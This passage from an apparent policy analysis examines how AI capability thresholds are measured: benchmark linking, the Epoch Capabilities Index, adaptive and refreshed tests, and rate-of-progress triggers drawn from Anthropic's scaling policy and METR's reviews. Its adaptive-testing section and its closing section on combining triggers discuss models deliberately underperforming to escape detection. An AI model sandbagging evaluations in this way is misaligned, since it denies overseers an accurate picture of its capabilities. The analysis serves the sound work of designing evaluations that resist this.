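|---|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Older model 2 | 88% | 18% | 2.0 |
| New model | 98% | 82% | 4.1 |

The older models' abilities come from test A. To place test B, it helps to rearrange the formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

On test B, the left side is −2.94 for the first older model and −1.52 for the second. The two models are one unit of ability apart, so the slope of test B is about 1.43. The second model's ability is therefore 1.52 / 1.43, or 1.06 units, below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 3.1. The new model scores 82%, so its ability is 1.06 units above this difficulty, or about 4.1.

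The cut-off is still an ability of 3, but it now corresponds to a score of 48% on test B. The new model is well above the cut-off, but test A alone could barely have shown how far above, because models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98% and 99% on it.

The link is fragile, though. If the first older model had got 7 of the 100 questions right instead of 5, the estimated difficulty of test B would be 3.4, the new model's estimated ability 4.8, and the cut-off 39% on test B. Two lucky answers would have moved the cut-off by nine percentage points. Linking works much better with many overlapping models, some of which score near the middle of the new test. Such models are rarely available, because designers make new tests hard for all current models.

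### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues applied this model to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treating each as a single question on which an AI model can earn partial credit. Results for individual questions would have been better, but many benchmarks don't have them. The study used 1,324 scores and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

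The ECI uses the same approach with different units. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score. The index does not use release dates or training compute.

A benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability, greatly affects how long the benchmark is useful. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model must gain about 13 points on that scale to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore more precise for models near 145. But the formula predicts that a model at 174 would score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, and at that level WeirdML gives about five times as much information. A test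 with a shallower slope is therefore probably the better choice for a trigger that needs to last, even though it is less precise for models near its difficulty level.

| Model | ECI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (anchor) |
| o3 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 150 (anchor) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166, later 169 |
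| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The 2026 values up to Astra's 166 come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the last two come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. These estimates are quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval ran from 151.5 to 158.4. It extended further above the estimate than below it, probably because few tests are hard enough to rule out a higher ability. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans about six months of progress at that rate.

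### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic's AECI adapts Epoch AI's method. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to the page *Epoch AI* in an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The same summary's page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method doesn't require every model to take every test, so Anthropic can estimate a model's score from the tests it has taken.

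Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so the link between them is weak, and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores. The scores are still close for older models. Kaplan's article puts o1 at 142.5 and GPT-4.5 at 137 on the AECI, and Epoch AI had them at 142.3 and 137.2 in late 2025. The largest gap among the models Kaplan lists is about two points, for o3. This agreement isn't very surprising, since Anthropic took most of its data on other companies' models from Epoch AI. The agreement is also weak evidence about new Claude models, whose scores depend more on tests that only Anthropic can see.

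With internal tests, Anthropic can write harder ones as soon as they're needed, without having to publish questions that would then leak into training data. But nobody outside the company can recalculate the score.

### Choosing the next question by ability

An adaptive test draws on a large bank of questions whose difficulty is already known. It starts with a question of medium difficulty, then picks a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The model soon faces questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly, which give the most information about its ability. If the slopes are the same, 190 of these matched questions measure as precisely as a fixed test of 1,000 questions on which the model scores 95%. If it scores 99% on the fixed test, 40 matched questions are enough.

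Testers must first estimate each question's difficulty and slope from other models' answers, then keep those values fixed. Two models can then get comparable scores even if they answered no questions in common.

Ho and colleagues cite five studies from 2020 to 2025 that applied item response theory to language models one question at a time, though over a narrower range of difficulty than their own. Epoch AI did the same for mathematics in its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, combining individual answers from tests as different in difficulty as MATH Level 5, a set of school competition problems, and the hardest part of FrontierMath. To fix the scale, it took the questions that the most models had answered and set the difficulty of the median one to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch was analyzing existing results, but an adaptive test also needs estimates of each question's difficulty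 and slope.

Epoch AI also had to correct some scores before it could link them, because the formula assumes that a very weak model scores 0% and a very strong one 100%. For WeirdML it used

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

and counted any negative result as 0. On a four-option test where faulty questions limit the highest possible score to 92.5%, a raw score of 85% becomes 89%. Without the correction, a limit set by bad questions would look like a limit on the model.

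Adaptive testing suits short questions much better than long tasks, because a bank with as few long tasks as METR's gives the tester little to choose from. Adaptive testing may also make deliberate underperformance harder to notice. On a fixed test, a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly looks suspicious. On an adaptive test, a model that fails the early questions gets only easier ones, so it might never reveal what it can do. Testers could counter this by adding a few hard questions at random, though this would make the results slightly less precise.

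### Refreshing the bank on a schedule

Questions leak, and developers train for them, so a question bank needs new ones. Testers can replace part of the bank every few months and keep the rest to link the old version to the new. The retained questions should stay equally difficult. If one leaks, models do better on it, and their estimated overall ability rises even if their actual ability hasn't. Testers should check whether any retained question has become easier relative to the others, and drop it from the link if it has.

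Testers can also run the new version of the test on stored older models, as with fresh text for measuring loss. These reference models can keep scores on the same scale even when testers replace all the questions at once, provided the prompts, tools and time limits stay the same.

Linked scales are especially useful when a benchmark changes but keeps its name. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 12 June announced version 2 of FrontierMath, which showed "a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Measuring how much of such an increase comes from the revised questions requires scores from models that have taken both versions.

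Each refresh adds a small error to the scale. If these errors are independent, with a standard deviation of half an ECI point, the scale will have drifted by about two points after 16 quarterly refreshes, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of refreshes. That drift is tolerable, since it is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. But if every refresh erred by half a point in the same direction, the scale would drift by eight points over the same four years.

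Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) shows how much maintenance a public scale takes. Epoch AI had added nine benchmarks to its collection in the previous month and then another 13, seven of which also went into the ECI.

### Tasks that models generate or harden

Hard questions take people a long time to write, so testers can have a model produce variations of existing tasks, or search a large pool for tasks that current models fail. OpenAI built its harder test of forbidden content in much the same way. Real software is another large source of hard tasks. In one test from the July newsletter, models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The work is autonomous and can take weeks, and the best score was 56%.

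To keep results comparable, testers have to run the same group of reference models on every new set of tasks, so that they can calculate its difficulty. Using the same recipe to make each set isn't enough. A recipe such as "tasks that the best current model fails" produces a harder set each year, so the same score would require more ability each time.

Testers shouldn't use those same reference models to choose the tasks. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, and testers keep the 500 it fails. Its recorded score on the new set is 0%, but if it tries again it will get about 50%. Testers who relied on the recorded failures would think the set far harder than it is and would set the percentage cut-off much too low. Generated tasks also need a reliable way to check answers. If a model writes both the task and its solution, the tasks that seem hardest may be the ones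 with wrong solutions.

### Contests with no top score

In a contest, models compete with each other instead of against a list of answers. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results into a scale on which the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that the Elo formula is, apart from its units, the item response formula with a slope of 1 and an opponent in place of a question. Elo ratings have no maximum. In a contest to build interactive 3D scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271 (95% interval 1,246 to 1,297) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204 (EconoTimes, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*, 2026). By the formula, Fable would win about 60% of their direct comparisons.

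To keep a rating of 1,300 comparable over time, testers have to leave some old competitors unchanged and freeze their ratings. Otherwise, the whole pool could improve while the average rating stayed the same. But a frozen competitor that loses every time gives no more information than a saturated question, so testers must keep adding stronger ones and linking their ratings to those of the old ones.

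Contests can also stop showing which player is stronger when nearly every game is a draw. Lewis points out that the best chess programs now nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so organisers make them play from unbalanced positions. A hacking contest between attacking and defending models might stay informative for longer. But it would measure attack skill relative to those defenders, and a hospital with ten-year-old software has much weaker defences. The ECI excludes Elo ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

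### A general score and a specific danger

Even a well-maintained general index measures only general ability. The argument for using one anyway is that AI abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model with a much higher ECI than its predecessor will probably be better at most things, including dangerous ones.

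The exceptions matter most for safety. Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A small model trained mainly on virology would be an example. General models are also stronger in some fields than in others. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Two models with the same ECI can differ substantially in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but when staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A trigger based on the index would have treated the two models alike, although Fable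 5.2 was clearly closer to doing a researcher's job. The tasks came from only one employer, but research work is close to what Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers.

A scale for a single field would measure the danger more directly than a general one. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a version built from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general pool, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

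Even this wouldn't support a long-lived cut-off in its present form. Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, and warns against using these field indexes for long-run trends. If hacking skill rose steadily faster than general ability in all models, the scaling would hide the difference, and a score of 165 on the Cyber ECI would mean more hacking skill each year. A framework would need a cyber scale with its own anchors.

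### Whether the steps are equal

Lewis mainly argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. Each degree on the Celsius scale is the same amount of extra heat, but the size of a step on the ECI depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose to turn scores into ability. Other curves fit the benchmark results about as well but would space the models differently. Epoch AI also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

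Epoch AI's *FAQ*, by contrast, describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale has some outside support. Ho and colleagues found that their score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the horizon. Lewis replies that the time horizon comes from a similar curve fitted to similar tests, so the agreement doesn't show that either scale has equal steps.

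Lewis seems to be right about this, but a single cut-off can still work. It only requires that models be ranked in the right order, and stretching part of the scale doesn't change which models are above the line. Lewis also finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. The objection is much more serious for rules that depend on the distance between scores, such as a requirement for new tests after every five-point rise or a limit on points per year.

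Linking uses the same curve, so the choice of curve affects a cut-off too. In the example with tests A and B, fitting a cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one moves the cut-off on test B from 48% to just under 40%. That change is as large as the one the two lucky answers caused, and collecting more answers wouldn't show which curve is right.

The choice of benchmarks can also bias the scale. If testers add many hard coding tests, models that are good at coding move up, and the same cut-off depends more on coding than before. Lewis thinks something like this may have happened in 2024, when reasoning models arrived together with many new tests of reasoning. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks.

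### Past scores that move

Epoch AI calculates all ECI scores together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another. The shifts are usually small. Between two published tables, o1's score rose from 142.28 to 142.67 and o3's from 146.76 to 147.06. GPT-5 nano is listed at 139.77 in one Epoch AI table and 138.81 in another.

Small shifts in score still matter when a model is near the trigger. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November newsletter, either because Epoch AI had more test results by then or because of the recalculation. If the trigger had been 168, the developer would have had no duties under the first estimate and full duties under the second.

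The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, add a less obvious problem because both are now far below the frontier. If new data made the measured gap between them 5% larger, Epoch AI would still set that gap at 20 points, so each point would represent slightly more ability. A model at 170 would drop to about 168 without any change in its own results. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks. That is reasonable for a research tool, but it could change a legal duty tied to "160 on the ECI".

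### When a model passes every linked test

Linking needs tests on which both old and new models get informative scores. If a new model is far better than its predecessors, there may be none. Besides its perfect score on ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra also reached 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

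Near the top of a test, small differences in score become large differences on the scale. With ARC-AGI's slope, going from 98% to 99% means a rise of more than three ECI points, or almost three months of progress, and one faulty question in a hundred could cause that rise. Epoch AI also requires four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on everything would have no ECI. A rule that relied on ECI without covering this case would place no duties on the most capable model in the world.

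A harder test doesn't fix this immediately. If every older model scores close to 0% on it and the new one scores 60%, testers know the new model is better but can hardly tell by how much. They need models that score in between, such as unreleased versions the developer may have saved during training.

### What a framework would have to specify

A threshold defined only as "160 on the ECI" leaves out most of what would determine whether a model exceeds it. The framework should fix a dated version of the scale, including the curve, the mix of subjects, and the difficulties and slopes of the existing tests. New tests could then be added without changing old scores. The framework should also name several reference models, including some close to the threshold.

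Open-weight models are convenient as reference models because anyone can store and run them. But in late 2025 the best ones scored about 145, almost nine points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. So the reference models nearest the cut-off would probably have to be closed, and their developers would have to keep them available for testing after withdrawing them from sale.

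The current questions should stay secret, or developers will train on them, deliberately or not. But secrecy makes the scale harder for outsiders to check. Publishing questions after they are retired from the bank would let outsiders look for errors and recalculate old scores.

Someone other than the developers should maintain the scale. Whoever maintains it decides which tests to add, when a question has leaked and how much effort goes into elicitation, and each decision can move a model across the threshold. Anthropic makes all these decisions for the AECI. Epoch AI is more independent, though Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index, and two of its five authors worked there.

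The framework also needs a rule for uncertainty, which could be to compare the cut-off with the upper end of a model's 90% interval instead of the central estimate. For Gemini 3 Pro, this would have raised the figure used from 154.0 to 158.4, an increase equal to about four months of progress. A model without a valid score, such as one that passes every linked test, should count as above the cut-off until its developer shows otherwise.

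Finally, the keeper should regularly compare the index with dangerous-capability results. If a model below the cut-off gives serious help with a biological weapon, the cut-off is too high. The comparison must include specialised models and models well below the cut-off. Even then, finding no dangerous model in a random sample of 20 would be compatible with up to about 14% of the models below the cut-off being dangerous. That evidence is good enough for deciding which models need closer testing soonest, but far too weak to excuse a model from safeguards.

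## Triggers based on the rate of progress

The triggers discussed so far all fire when a measure such as compute, loss or a score reaches a set level. A trigger can also fire when AI starts to improve unusually fast. Anthropic's threshold for automated research works partly this way, because AI that speeds up AI research could quickly lead to every other dangerous ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is an ordinary capability test, met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is based on speed and is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

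### How the wording changed

| Version | What must double | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI progress, with two years' worth in one | 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | That expected pace, and also the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without such contributions |

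Readers noticed that the wording of version 3.0 could refer to AI doubling either the pace at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic acknowledged this ambiguity when it published the correction, version 3.1, which specifies the pace of capability improvement.

The two readings differ widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one year, or 81-fold. If compute still triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of gains.

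Twice as much work from researchers would not achieve that, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal essay by a METR researcher, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of efficiency gains ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

Doubling labour alone makes efficiency gains about 1.4 times as fast and, in Anthropic's example, overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Tripling the pace of efficiency gains takes nine times the labour. A trigger based on researchers' productivity would therefore fire much earlier than one based on capabilities.

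The July version made the threshold harder to reach. The pace of progress must now be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Version 3.1 required only that a continuing trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely.

The tougher baseline is still a reasonable fix, because against a baseline of 2018 to 2024, the speed-up that came with reasoning models would have provided much of the required doubling, even though people had made that change.

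### Why better algorithms don't erode it

Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold, but they are part of the progress that a rate trigger measures. If efficiency did rise 27-fold in a year, a fixed compute threshold would end up far too high, but the same rise would set off the rate trigger.

However, a rate trigger doesn't respond to how capable models already are. At a steady 14 points a year on a capability index, models would gain 70 points in five years without setting it off. A rate trigger can show that people have less time to prepare than they thought, but a framework still needs other triggers for dangerous abilities.

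### Measuring the slope

To apply the trigger, a developer needs a baseline slope, which is how many points a year the best models used to gain on some scale. If a new model is x points above the old trend line, and the extra points built up over t years, the new pace relative to the baseline pace b is

r = (b + x / t) / b

In spring 2026 the baseline on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, was a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the baseline trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 scored one point above the trend. The table shows r for both models, assuming the faster pace began two, six or twelve months earlier.

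| Time over which the extra points built up | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Anthropic's pace of progress had more than tripled or barely changed, depending on the model and the period. Anthropic doesn't say whether the faster pace has to have lasted a full year.

A single model also can't show whether the trend has steepened or just jumped once. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new, larger class of models than Opus, so a one-off increase in size could explain much of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Including models that Anthropic had only used internally made the explanation much less plausible and raised the estimate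 of r from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Errors in the scores matter more for a slope than for a level. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the slope between two models six months apart has a standard error of about 4.2 points a year. This is equivalent to a standard error of 0.3 in r, so a measured doubling (r = 2) would be compatible with a true r anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6. Using more models over a longer period narrows this range but delays the answer.

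The steps of the scale also have to be equal, and Lewis doubts that they are in existing indexes. If each point near the top represents a fifth less ability than a point lower down, a measured doubling in the rate of progress is really a 1.6-fold increase.

### The sequence in 2026

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. It was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

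*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the overall factor was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible.

METR read the private version and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's own leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

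The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of AECI scores estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From a baseline of 13.6 points a year, that would be an increase to about 26 points a year.

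METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by then, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic revised its description of this risk twice in 15 days. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

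On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a further amendment to the filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

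### Judging a company or a model

The two November statements don't contradict each other. The threshold for speed can only apply to a series of models or the company that makes them, because a single model has no rate of progress. Whether Mythos 5.2 could replace Anthropic's researchers is a question about one model, and the system card reported that it did not seem close. METR (2026) tested the model and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but likewise thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

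The policy still ties the two questions together. Anthropic uses the whole threshold to define a "highly capable" model, and its pledge to delay development in some circumstances depends on it having such a model. Because the November determination rests on future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable. A framework could avoid this by applying security, record-keeping and oversight duties to the company once progress speeds up, and release duties to particular models.

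### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan is to

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
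- make its own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its outside bug-hunters are together;
- report on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Some of this work began before the trigger fired, as Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects. The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt stricter measures, including a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. In the November filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and promised further reports.

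These duties would also have been useful at a factor of 1.5. A company that may understand less and less about how its own AI systems do research needs the logs before progress accelerates, partly because they would help it measure the acceleration.

### When the result is on the line

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 0.4 AECI points a year on a baseline of 13.6, far smaller than the error in any score. Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2", matched its central estimate but made the result seem clear. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

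Assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed move the estimate much further. With different assumptions, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only uncertainty in the models' scores, not in these assumptions.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

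A framework should therefore specify the data, the method and what happens when the interval includes the cut-off. A result of 1.5 to 2.8 triggers the duties if only the upper end has to exceed two, but not if the lower end does. In the second case, a company could progress at double the pace for a long time without triggering them. Using the upper end seems right for less demanding duties such as logging, while more demanding ones could wait for a central estimate above two. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible, but version 3.4 doesn't set any.

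### Separating AI's share from everything else

The size of a speedup depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and, as METR guesses, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would still be about 1.18 times as fast as before. Measured against that baseline, the speedup is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times, rather than 1.9.

On a strict reading of version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold only if it doubles the pace of progress it would expect without AI. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, instead compares current progress with the historical pace and treats AI's contribution as a separate condition. On that reading, Cotra concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The wording allows both readings, which lead to different conclusions from the same data.

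The baseline can also rise. Anthropic attributed the 2025 speed-up mostly to causes other than AI. If a faster pace of that kind lasts for three generations of models, it can become the "fastest rate of extended progress", and the trigger is set at twice that rate. A baseline of 18 points a year instead of 13.6 would raise the trigger from about 27 points a year to 36 without any change in the wording. This would be a new kind of trigger decay, caused by a rising baseline rather than better algorithms. Fixing the dates of the baseline period in the framework would prevent it.

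If a trigger uses fixed dates, measuring AI's contribution matters more, because hiring or cheaper chips could also double the pace of progress. METR could rule out training compute as the cause of the speed-up because it had Anthropic's compute records. Staff numbers are just as easy to record, but their effect is harder to estimate. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much AI contributed.

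A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with its newest models and teams limited to older ones. This would slow some teams down, which may be why nobody seems eager to try it.

### A signal that arrives late

An index such as the AECI changes only when the results of research reach a finished model. Suppose a company's pace of research suddenly doubles, and new ideas take six months to get into a model. After those six months, its models would gain 13.6 points a year more than under the old trend. If the difference must reach five points to stand out from the noise, detecting it would take more than four additional months. The company would discover the change about ten months after it began, by which time it would have done research that would have taken 20 months at the old pace.

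METR had raised a related objection in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It said the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and it asked for indicators that would change earlier.

Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" partly solves the problem of waiting for benchmark scores, because a company can act once it expects a doubling. This is probably the best feature of the wording, and it allowed the trigger to fire in November. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. In the filing, Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish.

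### What outsiders could see

METR had unusually good access. It saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them, which show progress that can't be seen from public releases. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't public.

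Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. This is a serious concern, since rivals would want to know how one laboratory doubled its pace. But the redactions also mean that readers have to take the 80% figure on trust. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

A company could regularly publish the evidence that reveals little about its methods, such as the baseline dates, the number of models in the calculation, and the estimate with its interval, and share the rest only with reviewers. Publishing at regular dates would also stop the company from choosing when to release the results. In 2026 the public learned of the 1.97 figure almost four months after the date it applied to.

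### Measuring how much research AI does

Records of how a company works can change months before its models' scores do. Some are easy to collect but are poor measures of productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, with Claude writing much of it under their direction. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

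Surveys have a different weakness, which is that their results can be unreliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra's model gives a similar figure for the increase in labour needed to double overall progress, which is four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times later, once researchers have used up the easier ideas. But METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. It had also found that Anthropic's summary of an earlier staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

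A more precise question would help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much at the time.

The share of research work that AI does is closer to what the threshold is about. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it almost instantly, the remaining work limits the speed-up to

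1 / (1 − s)

The maximum speedup is 5 times when AI does 80% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. The last few percentage points therefore matter most, and a trigger set at "80% of the work" could fire long before the greatest acceleration. The share also has to measure people's time rather than lines of code. If AI writes 95% of the code but coding took only half of people's time, the maximum speedup is about 1.9 times.

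Tests of research skill can add to these records, but they often stop being hard enough as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

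The logs that Anthropic plans to keep could provide a better measure. Every quarter, reviewers could take a random sample of experiments and record whether a person or a model proposed each one, wrote the code, ran it and decided what to do next. A rise in the share of decisions made by models would be an early reason to strengthen oversight, but it would not prove that progress had sped up. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try far more ideas, which used to take a day or two each to implement. Many quick experiments can still produce nothing useful.

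## Combining triggers and controlling who may move them

No single measure is both available early and closely related to the danger, so a framework can use several, each for the job it does tolerably well. An easily obtained early measure identifies the models worth examining, a score on a general scale determines how soon testers must test a model again, and the results of dangerous-capability tests determine the safeguards.

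OpenAI already has part of this structure. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and for each test it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, before it makes a recommendation.

### Any one trigger or all of them

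Anyone who combines two triggers has to decide whether a duty applies when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose each trigger misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two is enough | 1% | 36% |
| Both must fire | 19% | 4% |

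Selecting models when either trigger is met works well because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. Requiring both triggers makes sense only for very burdensome duties such as a halt, and even then it nearly doubles the share of dangerous models that get through.

A filter followed by a test flags a model only if both fire, because nobody tests a model that the filter has missed. With the rates above, one filter and one test together miss 19% of dangerous models. If the filter consists of two measures and either is enough to send a model to testing, the combination misses 10.9% of dangerous models and flags 7.2% of harmless ones, but testers have to examine 36% of the harmless models instead of 20%.

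In practice, errors often have a common cause. Suppose half of each trigger's misses happen because the model deliberately underperforms, which defeats both triggers at once. A rule that takes effect when either trigger is met would then miss 5.3% of dangerous models instead of 1%. Two tests of hacking skill protect less well than one such test plus a compute figure, because a model can't change its compute figure by underperforming.

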